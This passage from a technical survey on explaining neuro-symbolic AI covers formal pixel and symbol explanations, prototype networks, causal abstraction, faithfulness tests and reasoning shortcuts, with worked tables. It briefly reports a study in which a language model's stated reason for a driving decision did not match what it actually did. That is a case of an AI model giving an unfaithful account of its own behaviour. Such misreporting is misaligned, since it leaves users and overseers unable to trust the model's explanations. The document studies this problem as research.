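| Method | Two 3-digit numbers (4,704 pixels) | 10-digit string (7,840 pixels) | Maze (10,000 pixels) |
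|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, full guarantee | 1,413 (2 min) | 1,422 (3 min) | 1,617 (8 min) |
| Two stages, local guarantee | 932 (2 min) | 742 (2 min) | 1,033 (10 min) |
| Two stages, SHAP for pixels | 1,131 (1 s) | 1,570 (1 s) | 1,728 (1 s) |
| SHAP on the whole system | 430 (9 min) | 435 (26 min) | 456 (21 h) |
| SHAP on the neural model | 2,687 (7 s) | 4,474 (10 s) | 7,038 (5 min) |

The first stage produced short explanations. On average it selected between two and three of the six digits in the number comparison, about three of the ten digits in the string, and between four and five of the 25 cells in the maze. A person could check an explanation of this size. The full pixel explanations contained between 12 and 30 per cent of all the pixels, depending on the task. (The paper also gives percentages, but for the three-digit comparison they do not match its pixel counts.)

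SHAP applied to the whole system selected the fewest pixels, but they were scattered over every digit or cell, and Paul and colleagues say these explanations make no sense. Pixel count alone is therefore a poor measure of quality. The paper's other measure, the share of images in which an explanation selects any pixels, is more informative here because it shows whether the explanation concentrates on the symbols that matter.

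Paul and colleagues otherwise judged the quality of explanations by looking at the pictures. They criticise SHAP on the neural model for highlighting the first digit of a string when that digit was irrelevant to the correct answer. But the neural model might have used that digit anyway, in which case the explanation was faithful and the fault was in the model. Settling this would take a test on the model, such as replacing the first digit and checking whether the prediction changes.

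The appearance of a formal explanation also depends on the order in which the program removes pixels, which the designers choose. If the program starts at the top left of an image and works down, the remaining pixels tend to lie near the bottom. Paul and colleagues therefore remove dark pixels and those near the edges first, which leaves mostly bright pixels near the centre. The result looks more like a digit, and the guarantee is just as valid. But the picture doesn't show that the network relies on the strokes, because a different order could have produced a different set of pixels with the same guarantee.

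The version with SHAP in the second stage is a sensible compromise when time is short. It proves which symbols force the decision but only estimates which pixels matter for each symbol, so readers need to know which part is proved. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* proposes including the fidelity of each layer in the explanation, and describes extending existing methods to this task as an open problem.

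### What limits the size of the system

The verifier must rule out every possible counterexample, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the network's size. Paul and colleagues could not apply Marabou to their purely neural models in a reasonable time. The two-stage method worked because its network had only a very small task. Tasks such as reading a pupil's handwriting or interpreting speech need much larger networks, for which proofs about raw inputs such as pixels remain difficult.

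Probabilities add a further difficulty. The two-stage method assumes that the network passes one label per image to the program, whereas DeepProbLog and Scallop can reason with the probabilities of all the labels. In the uncertain sum above, the two-stage method would explain why 0+0 makes 0, although DeepProbLog would answer 2. The two calculations usually agree when the network is confident, so the difference matters most in uncertain cases.

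Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) address the probabilistic case in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*. They ask whether a system's output is robust, meaning that small changes to the input can't alter it. This property is closely related to the local guarantee. They show that answering the question exactly is NP^#P-hard, which puts it among problems that combine a search for counterexamples with counting possible worlds, so they developed an approximate method.

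### Between symbols and pixels

Other researchers have looked for features larger than pixels that do not depend on a logic program. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, argue that pixels are the wrong level of abstraction for the person receiving an explanation. They work with networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are typical parts of training images. Such a network might classify a bird as a royal penguin because part of the image resembles a royal penguin's beak. The usual explanation lists a fixed number of the closest matches, often ten.

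Their penguin example shows why this can mislead. The network gives five prototypes the following scores for an image and multiplies each score by a weight for each species:

| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

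The royal penguin wins by 115 to 47. An explanation that gives only "royal beak, with a score of 8" also fits an image that scores 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the neck patch. The network would classify that bird as an emperor, by 137 to 115.

Adding the second-highest score is enough for a guarantee. The explanation then includes the royal beak's score of 8, the emperor neck patch's score of 3, and the fact that no other prototype scores more than 3. Even in the worst case for the royal penguin, where both remaining emperor-favouring prototypes score 3 and the royal crest scores 0, the royal penguin wins by 95 to 81. The added prototype is evidence for the wrong species, but it belongs in the explanation because its score limits how strong the remaining evidence can be.

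Real networks need far more prototypes than this. The average guaranteed explanation contained more than ten on every dataset except one of handwritten digits, and 239 for photographs of 200 bird species. Soria and colleagues conclude that explanations of this size are arguably not interpretable, and they attribute this more to the networks than to the method. Wrong predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones. For photographs of cars, explanations averaged 141 prototypes for wrong predictions and 12 for correct ones. The explanations were least useful where the model made mistakes, as were the rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted from KBANN.

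The length of a guaranteed explanation depends heavily on the network's design. *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to several other types of prototype network. One of these, PIP-Net, has few links between prototypes and classes, none of them negative. Its guaranteed explanations for the bird photographs averaged 18 prototypes, with wide variation. A designer who wants short explanations can therefore plan for them before training, although 18 image fragments are still a lot for a person to compare.

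Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, use named concepts instead of unnamed prototypes. They locate these concepts inside an ordinary image network with the help of a second model trained on pictures and captions. They then look for a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when they erase the others. For some pictures of ships, keeping "harbour" was enough, so a reader can see immediately that the network may be recognising the surroundings rather than the ship.

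The guarantee is weaker here, because checking every combination of up to 300 concepts is impossible. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original prediction, which lets one check replace the whole search. They support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it, and it could fail if, for example, restoring "water" made the network mistake a car for a boat. Erasing one concept may also disturb others. A single image can have hundreds or thousands of minimal explanations, which the team summarises by counting those that recur across many images.

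### What the proof leaves open

If the verifier works correctly and its model of the system is accurate, a formal explanation of the computation holds for every input. This is a much stronger result than a high fidelity score, which covers only the tested cases.

The proof does not establish that the symbols are right. Suppose someone writes a 1 and the network reads it as 0. The second stage will find pixels that force the reading 0, and the proof will be correct even though the reading is wrong. A network may also consistently give a symbol an unintended meaning. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut, and the section on what symbols mean discusses it.

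The coarse level is more helpful for catching a simple misreading. A person who sees "0" next to an image of a 1 can spot the mistake without knowing anything about networks. They can also easily check the reasoning about leading digits by hand. *Π-NeSy* (2025), which derives explanations from rules over a network's outputs, offers wording that suits such readers, in which the conclusion stays the same "even if" certain facts hold. For the binary numbers, the explanation would be "even if the last two digits of both numbers were different, the answer would still be no".

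At the pixel level, nobody can tell by looking whether a set of 1,400 pixels guarantees the network's reading, so a teacher would have to trust the verifier. A developer could still use the set to investigate a misreading, for example by checking whether it includes a smudge or part of the page background.

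## When is a coarse explanation a faithful summary of the finer one?

Verifiers can handle only small networks, and explanations in terms of "motivation" or "skills" usually come without a proof, so researchers have to test these explanations instead. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two standards for such a test. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's, meaning that each value in the explanation is close to the value the network computes at that stage.

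Fidelity measures only the first of these standards. A teacher who reads that the model predicts a pupil will do well because of good skills needs the second, because that explanation describes a step inside the model. A researcher who wants to revise a theory from the model's weights also needs the second.

### A rule that fits every pupil and is still wrong

Suppose a small model uses two constructs, A and B, and one input, p, that bypasses both. All three are either on or off, and the model predicts a high score if:

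```
2A + 2B + 1.5p > 3
```

The coarse explanation leaves out p and reads "high if A and B".

| A | B | p | Sum | Model | Coarse rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 0 | low | low |
| off | off | on | 1.5 | low | low |
| off | on | off | 2 | low | low |
| off | on | on | 3.5 | **high** | **low** |
| on | off | off | 2 | low | low |
| on | off | on | 3.5 | **high** | **low** |
| on | on | off | 4 | high | high |
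| on | on | on | 5.5 | high | high |

The rule agrees with the model in six of the eight cases. It fails when p and exactly one construct are on, because p can then replace the missing construct.

Unnamed units can substitute for constructs in the AutoThinking network too. The rule "high if concepts and skills" gives the same result as the published weights in only 20 of the 32 possible on-off combinations of the network's five units.

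Suppose the data contain no pupil who has p and exactly one construct. The coarse rule then matches the model for every pupil, so its fidelity is 100 per cent, even on new pupils from the same population. But if we switch B off inside the model for a pupil for whom all three are on, the sum falls from 5.5 to 3.5 and the prediction stays high, whereas under the coarse rule it should become low. The rule therefore gives the right output for this pupil but is wrong about what the output depends on.

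### Two routes to the same result

The theory of causal abstraction turns this check into a general condition. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe it as two routes that have to end in the same place. On the first route, one makes a change in the detailed model, lets it compute, and summarises the result in coarse terms. On the second, one translates the change into coarse terms and lets the coarse model compute. In symbols:

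```
τ(L after change i) = H after change ω(i)
```

The function τ translates states of the detailed model L into states of the coarse model H, and ω translates changes to L into changes to H. H is an abstraction of L if the equation holds for every permitted change and every starting point. In the example, τ keeps A, B and the output and drops p. When B is switched off for the pupil above, the left side of the equation is "high" and the right side is "low", so the coarse rule is not an abstraction of the model.

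A coarse explanation can omit a lot of detail and still be faithful. The rule "high if at least two of A, B and p are on" contains none of the weights, yet it agrees with the model in all eight cases. The first rule failed because of what it left out, and adding the exact weights of A and B would not have fixed it.

Grouping inputs under one name can also break the condition. Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing several variables with their sum if two settings with the same sum can lead to different outcomes. The Estonian KBANN has this problem because growth mindset feeds "learnt knowledge" as well as "motivation". With the illustrative weights used earlier, raising growth mindset by one point adds 2.5 to the final sum, only 0.5 of it through "motivation". Raising another motivational measure, with a weight of 1 in "motivation" and no other links, adds only 0.5. Both changes raise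 "motivation" by one point, so the effect of more motivation in this model depends on which input raised it.

A developer who directly raised the "motivation" unit in the network would always get 0.5. Whether the coarse weight is faithful therefore depends on which changes one allows. In Beckers and Halpern's example, a detailed model has 99 voters and a coarse one has three groups of 33. Voters in the same group respond to advertisements in the same way, so the coarse model works for changes to the advertising, but it cannot represent changing voter 3's mind. Similarly, a coarse explanation of a pupil may be accurate about changes to whole constructs but useless for a teacher thinking about one habit.

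### Copying a construct from one pupil to another

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied these definitions to neural networks, where the usual test is an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. A tester runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source, then runs the base again with the value of one construct replaced by its value from the source. The tester does the same with the coarse model. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which both models give the same output.

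Fidelity is the special case of this measure in which the base and the source are the same pupil, so the swap changes nothing and the test only compares outputs.

For the bypass model, the coarse rule has 100 per cent fidelity but agrees with the model on 83 per cent of swaps. With the two troublesome combinations missing, the data contain six kinds of pupil. Copying B from each kind to every kind, including itself, gives 36 swaps, and the rule agrees with the model in 30 of them. All six failures involve a pupil who has p.

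### What fidelity on new pupils can establish

Fidelity is the easiest test to run and needs no access to the model's internals. It can refute an explanation, since a rule that gives different outputs can't be computing the same thing. A high score is harder to interpret. The AutoThinking model predicted a high result for 62 of its 85 test players, so a rule that always answers "high" would have a fidelity of 73 per cent.

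Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this kind of baseline. They ask whether an observer who has seen a model's answer can predict its answer to a similar case, first without the model's explanation and then with it:

```
gain = (accuracy with - accuracy without) / (1 - accuracy without)
```

If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. One study measured this gain for 18 language models, using other language models as observers and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differed in at most two recorded features. The gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, but between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 explained that it would not swerve a car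 because it avoided taking active measures, but it did swerve when the pedestrians' genders were reversed.

All their cases came from real datasets, because edited cases in earlier work were often incoherent, such as patient records that made no medical sense. That is a good reason, but using only real cases can leave errors undetected. In the bypass example, pairs of real pupils would never reveal the error, and an observer who knew only the coarse rule would predict the model's output for them perfectly.

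### Taking something away

Another family of tests removes an input and records whether the output changes. These tests work on any model and can show that a particular prediction depends on that input, but they can miss the influence of redundant inputs. For the pupil with A, B and p all on, removing any one of them leaves the prediction high, so each looks unnecessary, even though removing any two makes the prediction low. Removing p from all six kinds of pupil in the data changes no predictions, so p looks irrelevant even though the model gives it a weight of 1.5.

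The missing input also has to be replaced with some value, and zero may be an unrealistic choice. AutoThinking players collected 63 small cheeses on average, so a player with none is very unlike the ones the network learned from. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that in such cases the test measures how the model extrapolates, not what the input normally does. Their language model, Steerling-8B, was trained on text with randomly masked words, so missing words are a normal part of its input. A designer of an educational model could hide random inputs during training for the same reason.

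Rules can also be removed. Cutting the links from A and B makes every prediction in the bypass example low, which correctly shows that no high prediction in the data remains without the constructs, but doesn't show that p can replace one of them. In a larger network, the other parts have adjusted to the rule during training, so some of the damage from cutting it may come from its sudden absence.

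Researchers more often remove a rule and retrain the model, as Hooshyar and colleagues did with the base version of Responsible-DKT. This instead measures what the rule contributed to learning. A retrained network may reach the same predictions in another way, so unchanged accuracy would not prove that the original network ignored the rule.

### Changing a construct on purpose

Interventions on constructs test the coarse explanation most directly, because they change the quantities it names. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a unit represents a property. The unit's value must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and copying in a value from elsewhere must be able to make the model mistake the case. Many studies test only the first criterion. A unit can track pupils' skills closely without affecting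 the output, much as the "conformation" unit remained in the DNA network after it had stopped affecting the result.

Madsen and colleagues require that someone predict the effect of a change from the explanation before making it. If ξ is the tolerated error, then:

```
|observed change in output - predicted change| ≤ ξ
```

This requirement, which they call agreement, makes a construct intervention more informative than a simple removal. Switching B off for the pupil with all three on leaves the prediction high. On its own, this result only suggests that B was unimportant for this pupil. But the coarse rule predicts "low" here, so the result also refutes the rule.

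The test shows what a unit does in the calculation, but it can't show whether a unit called "skills" measures skills or whether other information leaks through it, which are questions about what the symbols mean.

### States the model never saw

Madsen and colleagues add a second requirement, validity. An intervention must not push the model into states its training didn't cover, since its response there may be arbitrary. For constructs, the new value must lie within the range the model has already produced. Geiger and colleagues' swaps meet this requirement automatically, because each copied value comes from a real input.

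But a value that occurs in the data can still create a combination that doesn't. In the bypass example, B is often off and p is often on, but nobody in the data has A and p without B. All six swaps on which the coarse rule failed produce combinations of this kind. A tester who allowed only combinations found in the data would discard these six swaps, and the coarse rule would pass all 30 that remain.

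How strictly an explanation should have to match the model on unseen combinations depends on the model and its use. In a short sum with known weights, the response to an unseen combination follows from the same arithmetic as every other prediction, so there is no reason to ignore it. A deep network is less predictable outside its training data, and a failure there may reveal little about how it treats actual pupils. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) treats agreement on natural data as observational and agreement under interventions as causal. Reporting both figures would let a school decide how strict to be. Pupils with the missing combination may well turn up if the school plans to use the model on a new year group or a new version of the game.

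### Retraining, and rules planted in advance

An unstable explanation is a poor basis for theory, as the Estonian rankings suggest, but a stable explanation can still be unfaithful. Suppose a second training run produces a model that predicts a high score when 2A + 2B + 0.5p exceeds 3. It gives the same predictions as the first model for all six kinds of pupil, but p is now too weak to replace a construct, so the rule "high if A and B" is correct in all eight cases. The two networks are equally accurate, but only the second has a faithful coarse explanation of this form. Someone who retrained the model and found the same rule with the same fidelity could not tell from that result which of the two they had. A method that always printed the experts' original rules would also be perfectly stable, whatever the networks computed. Retraining is still the way to learn whether a finding would recur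 in another network.

Researchers can check a method's answer by testing it on a network whose rule they already know. Geiger and colleagues use a task with four shapes in two pairs, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. A short algorithm solves it by checking each pair and comparing the two results. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a network by hand so that it carries out this algorithm.

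In one example, the base input has two triangles in its first pair and a triangle and a square in its second. The intermediate results are "match" and "no match", which differ, so the answer is "false". If the first result is replaced with one from a source input whose first pair doesn't match, both results are "no match" and the answer should become "true". The network's output also changes to "true". The network agrees with the algorithm on all of the more than half a million possible swaps.

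When the same network learns the task from examples, the algorithm can no longer be read from its weights. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents a method that looks for the algorithm by rotating the network's internal values into new coordinates. In these coordinates, the algorithm is again an abstraction of the network. The network had represented each construct across several units. Training could also spread "motivation" over several units in KBANN, even though one of them is labeled with that name.

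Recovering a planted rule is evidence that an explanation method works, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation of a real model is faithful. Hao's hand-built networks provided a similar test of gradient scores. The rule has to be in the weights, because a network trained on data that follows the rule may learn something else that fits the data.

Because these tests have so many blind spots, it's sensible to combine them. Sun (2026) similarly concludes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that no single measure suffices for every language-model task. For a KBANN, fidelity and swaps between pupils would be a good starting pair, since both require few resources and swaps catch errors that fidelity can't.

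### How much detail does a faithful explanation need?

In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) looked for the simplest faithful explanation by starting with very little detail and adding more until it passed a test. They worked with symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of data. One language model described the formula in words, and another tried to reconstruct the formula from the description alone. The description passed if the two formulas' outputs differed by no more than 2 per cent of the outcome's standard deviation on each of 200 inputs, drawn evenly from the permitted range. If it failed, the first model wrote a more detailed one.

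They ran this procedure 250 times on five datasets, and 84 per cent of the runs ended with a description that passed. The paper gives the levels as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Detail requested | Runs that first passed here |
|---|---|
| Overall trend | 10 |
| Each term and its direction | 133 |
| Relative size of the effects | 33 |
| Curves and interactions | 23 |
| Full term-by-term account | 11 |
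| No description passed | 40 |

Most of the successes came at the second level, and Mayrhuber and colleagues conclude that a faithful explanation often doesn't need full mathematical detail. However, the formulas had only 3 to 17 elements, while the AutoThinking network has 45 links from inputs to units, not counting the final sum. Larger formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was weak (0.28). In four of the five datasets, the level needed varied more between repeated attempts at one formula than between formulas, so it partly reflects chance variation in the two language models' output.

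The levels also describe the instruction rather than the resulting text. The second model normally can't reproduce a formula to within 2 per cent from a description that gives only the direction of each effect. To pass, the description would have to include the coefficients anyway, or the model would have to guess them. No person read the descriptions, and Mayrhuber and colleagues propose a study with domain experts as a next step.

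One strength of the test is that it draws inputs evenly from the whole range, so they include combinations that the data may lack. A version for on-off constructs would therefore have caught the error in the bypass rule.

Two of the datasets show the difference between faithfulness and truth. In one, the fitted formulas explained only 12 to 30 per cent of the variation in the data, but 90 per cent of the runs described those formulas faithfully. In the other, the data came from a known formula with four variables and a square root, but the search always found the product of two variables, which fitted almost perfectly. All 50 runs described this product correctly. Those descriptions were faithful to the model, though they would have been wrong as descriptions of the original formula. Similarly, an explanation of a KBANN that matches educational theory may be less faithful to the network than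 one that doesn't.

Gauderis and colleagues generalize this search. They first set the faithfulness an explanation must reach, then look for the least complex explanation that reaches it. If faithfulness and complexity were combined into one score, a very simple explanation could score well despite being wrong. They also require each part of the explanation to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct, within a tolerance, what the corresponding part of the model does, so matching the model's outputs is not enough.

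By this standard, where a summary includes detail matters more than how much it includes. For example, the bypass rule becomes exact with one added condition. The two short rules given earlier for AutoThinking work because they include the unnamed units. A report that listed the weights of debugging, simulation and functions would be longer than those rules and would still describe the final step incorrectly.

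### Can a simple account be faithful at all?

A more basic objection is that no short explanation of a large network could match its internal steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take seriously the possibility that a network depends on what they call alien concepts, which matter to its calculations but which no person could understand. They also conjecture the opposite, that people can understand everything important in such a system, but offer no argument for it. Even without alien concepts, an accurate low-level account may not lead to a useful high-level one, just as nobody expects a biologist to derive an ecosystem's behavior from particle physics.

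The objection is strongest if an explanation must match the network layer by layer. Gauderis and colleagues doubt that layers are the right units, because designers can often merge or split them without changing what the network computes. Causal abstraction requires the coarse model to match only the parts that its variables stand for. The model may leave out the rest if doing so never changes the result. This is a modest requirement for a KBANN, since each construct already has its own unit. But the objection is serious for the recurrent path in Responsible-DKT, where the intermediate values are lists of learned numbers.

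Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, offer a different reply. They hold that high-level models in science are in general only approximate, and that one can measure by how much. Their examples include the ideal gas law and El Niño, a pattern in sea temperatures that summarises readings from a large grid of points in the Pacific. To measure the error of a coarse model, they take both routes for every permitted change and record how far apart the results are:

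```
error = the largest distance, over all changes i and starting points,
        between τ(L after change i) and H after change ω(i)
```

An error of zero means the abstraction is exact. The researcher chooses how to measure distance, and the choice should depend on how the abstraction will be used. For example, a school might count missing a struggling pupil as a larger error than a false alarm.

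The largest error can be too strict a measure, because it may come from a change that nobody would make. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F, which in principle could be done by overheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan makes that very unlikely. They therefore also define an average error, weighted by how likely each way of making the change is, and a measure of how often the error is serious.

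Worst-case and average error give a usable answer for the "motivation" example. According to the construct's weight, one more point of motivation adds 0.5 to the final sum. That is exactly right when the increase comes through a measure that feeds only "motivation", but 2.0 too low when it comes through growth mindset, so the worst-case error is 2.0. If one in four increases came through mindset and the rest through measures that feed only "motivation", the average error would be 0.5, as large as the predicted effect itself. No teacher should act on a weight with that much error, which a label such as "approximately faithful" would not make clear.

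Beckers and colleagues show that a small error in the detailed model may also become a large one in the coarse model. Suppose someone rounded each weight and the threshold in the final step of AutoThinking to the nearest half. No number would change by more than 0.23. But for a player with "concepts", "skills" and unnamed unit 1 on and the other two units off, the sum would rise from 4.60, below the threshold of 4.64, to 5.0, above the new threshold of 4.5, and the prediction would change from low to high. Validation therefore has to compare the coarsest explanation with the original network, not just check each level separately.

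The reply only partly answers the objection, because a measurable error can still be large. For some models, every explanation short enough to read may have an error too large to accept. Madsen and colleagues deal with this by reporting what is missing. Steerling-8B's score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from concepts plus a remainder that no concept accounts for. A coarse explanation of AutoThinking could include a similar line. For the cheese collector described earlier, if all five units were on, it would be "a further 6.61 of the 9.43 points came from units without a name". The exact sum doesn't make Steerling-8B's account short, though, since its designers began with a library of more than 33,000 concepts.

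Designers can also reduce the error during training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains a network to behave like a chosen coarse model under interchange interventions. *CAuSE* (2025) uses the same kind of objective to train explanations in words, penalising any difference between the two sets of output probabilities after a swap. An educational model could be trained this way to respond to changes in "skills" as the experts' rule requires, though it would probably lose some accuracy if the rule is wrong about pupils. The final check would then need swaps between pupils not used in training, for the same reason that measuring fidelity needs held-out data.

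## Do the symbols mean what their names say?

Tests of faithfulness compare an explanation with the network it explains, not with the world. They can show that a unit labelled "red light" makes a driving system stop, but not that the unit responds to red lights. Training often doesn't ensure this either. Most neural-symbolic systems learn from examples that give only the final answer, because labels for the intermediate symbols are expensive. A network may therefore reach the right answers using symbols that don't mean what their names say.

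### Right answers from wrong symbols

Suppose a system looks at two handwritten bits and has to decide whether they differ, an operation called exclusive-or (XOR). A network reads the images and a fixed rule compares the readings. The table shows a network that reads correctly and one that swaps 0 and 1:

| Images | Correct readings | Swapped readings | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | no |
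| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no |

The swapping network gets every answer right even though it misreads every bit. More data would not reveal the error, because the table already contains every possible case. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which the system satisfies its rules and answers correctly although its symbols stand for the wrong things.

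The driving system described earlier, which mistakes pedestrians for red lights, has the same fault. Both mean "stop", so telling them apart doesn't improve the network's decisions. The error does harm only under other rules, such as one that lets an ambulance pass a red light.

Weaker supervision allows cruder shortcuts. Marra and colleagues describe a system that is given images of three digits and whose only supervision is the rule that the first two must add up to the third. The system can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

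*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) introduced the idea of shortcuts to neural-symbolic AI and argues that they can affect any system whose training objective ignores the quality of its concepts. AutoThinking fits that description, because its training compared predicted final scores with real ones but had no labels for "skills". "Mastered" in Responsible-DKT is less vulnerable to shortcuts, because a simple count of answers defines it.

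### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, worked out how many shortcuts a task allows. They describe a network by a map α, which gives the symbols that the network reports for each true combination of symbols g. A map fits the training data if the rule gives the right answer for every combination that occurs there:

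```
shortcuts = (number of maps α with rule(α(g)) = rule(g)
             for every g in the training data) - 1
```

Suppose the network in the XOR task processes both images at once. The combinations 00 and 11 have the same answer, so the network can map each to either one, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. The combinations 01 and 10 also give 4, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 maps in total. Subtracting the correct map leaves 15 shortcuts. If one network reads each image separately, only the correct map and the one that swaps 0 and 1 fit the data, which leaves one shortcut.

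The number of shortcuts depends on the rules and on the network's design. With two bits A and B, computing 2A + B allows no shortcuts, because the four combinations give four different answers. "A or B" has the same answer for three combinations, so if the network processes both images together, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps produce the right answers, and 26 of them misidentify the bits.

Whether a system learns the intended meanings also depends on its training data. Suppose it learns to add from only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* shows that two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, remove every such shortcut. The system must read 5 correctly to get 5 + 5 = 10. Once 5 is fixed, 4 + 5 = 9 determines 4 and 5 + 3 = 8 determines 3, and then 3 + 2 = 5 determines 2.

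Finally, the training objective can rule out some maps. If the system also has to reconstruct each image from its symbols, it can't read a 2 and a 4 as the same digit. But it can still swap them, because each symbol corresponds to one kind of image even after a swap.

The formula assumes that an input determines its true symbols and that those symbols determine the answer. Clearly written digits meet both conditions, but a pupil's motivation meets neither, because pupils with identical records may differ in motivation and equally motivated pupils may get different marks. The count therefore can't be applied directly to an educational model, although the causes it identifies still apply.

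For suitable tasks, designers can count the possible maps before training. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a tool that turns the count into a logic problem for a solver. For three bits and a complete set of examples, the tool found 6 maps that fit the rule "all three are 1" and 24 that fit XOR. Both counts include the correct map. With a single example, the count for XOR rose to 192.

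*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines only whether any shortcut exists. It traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the one between pedestrians and red lights. Checking pairs of symbols for swaps is not enough, because a task that permits no swaps may still permit a longer cycle, in which the network reads A as B, B as C and C as A.

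### How often systems learn them

A possible shortcut may not occur in practice, so Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system and examined their symbols. DeepProbLog reasons with probabilities, as in the digit sums described earlier. Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) replace true and false with degrees of truth. Semantic Loss adds a penalty for breaking the rules and uses a neural layer to produce the answer.

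They began with complete training data and kept training until they had 30 nearly perfect runs of each system. On XOR with three bits, every run had learned a shortcut. On sums of two digits, 97 per cent of DeepProbLog runs, 83 per cent of Semantic Loss runs and all LTN runs had. When the systems processed each bit or digit separately, none did. (With three bits, unlike two, swapping 0 and 1 everywhere reverses the answer, so a network that reads every bit in the same way can't use that shortcut.)

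Reading each digit separately was not enough when the training data were incomplete. In a harder version of the sums, the training set had only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, all either two even digits or two odd digits. Swapping even and odd digits could then leave every sum correct, just as 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both make 12. The team also tested DeepProbLog on real driving photographs with 21 yes-or-no concepts. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine how many cases of a class a system finds with how often it is right when it reports that class.

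| Task | System | Answers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd sums | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even and odd sums | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Even and odd sums | LTN | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving photographs | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

Random guessing would identify about one digit in ten, so scores this close to zero suggest that the network misreads digits systematically rather than randomly. The driving result is less clear because some concepts are hard to see. Even when the team trained the network directly on labels for all the concepts, it scored only 60.3. Shortcuts can therefore account for roughly 20 points of the shortfall, and difficult images or poor labels probably account for much of the rest.

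Bortolotti and colleagues built their benchmark suite, rsbench, to measure what happens when the rules change. One task uses computer-generated traffic scenes and then introduces the emergency rule for ambulances. They compared DeepProbLog and LTN with an ordinary network, a network based on CLIP (a model pretrained on images and captions), and a concept bottleneck model, which learns its final step from data. These are average F1 scores over ten runs:

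| System | Answers | Symbols | Answers under the emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| LTN | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Ordinary network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| CLIP-based network | 90 | 43 | 81 |

All five systems got worse, as one would expect if their symbols were unreliable. But the system with the highest average symbol score lost 15 points and the one with the lowest lost 9, so a higher score did not guarantee a smaller drop. The average covers every concept in the scene, while the emergency rule depends mainly on telling red lights from pedestrians and other obstacles. For the ordinary and CLIP-based networks, the team also had to use a separate method to extract the concepts after training, which can add errors. Scoring each concept the new rule uses would be more informative than the average.

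### Predicting the concepts first

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, predicts named concepts from the input and then the answer from those concepts. The final step is usually a weighted sum, so a reader can see how much each concept contributes. Unlike DeepProbLog, the model needs no rules from experts, but it does need labels for at least some concepts. Without labels, training does not tie the model's units to the concepts they are named after.

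A system that also learns the final step can go wrong in more ways. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes joint reasoning shortcuts, in which a system gives the right answers using the wrong concepts, the wrong rule, or both. In the XOR task, for example, the unit for the first bit could encode the answer instead of the bit, and the learned final step could copy it. Joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Concept labels help less against them, because a model may learn accurate concepts and still combine them by the wrong rule.

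A KBANN is in a similar position, since only the experts' initial weights tie a unit to its name.

### When a concept carries more than its name

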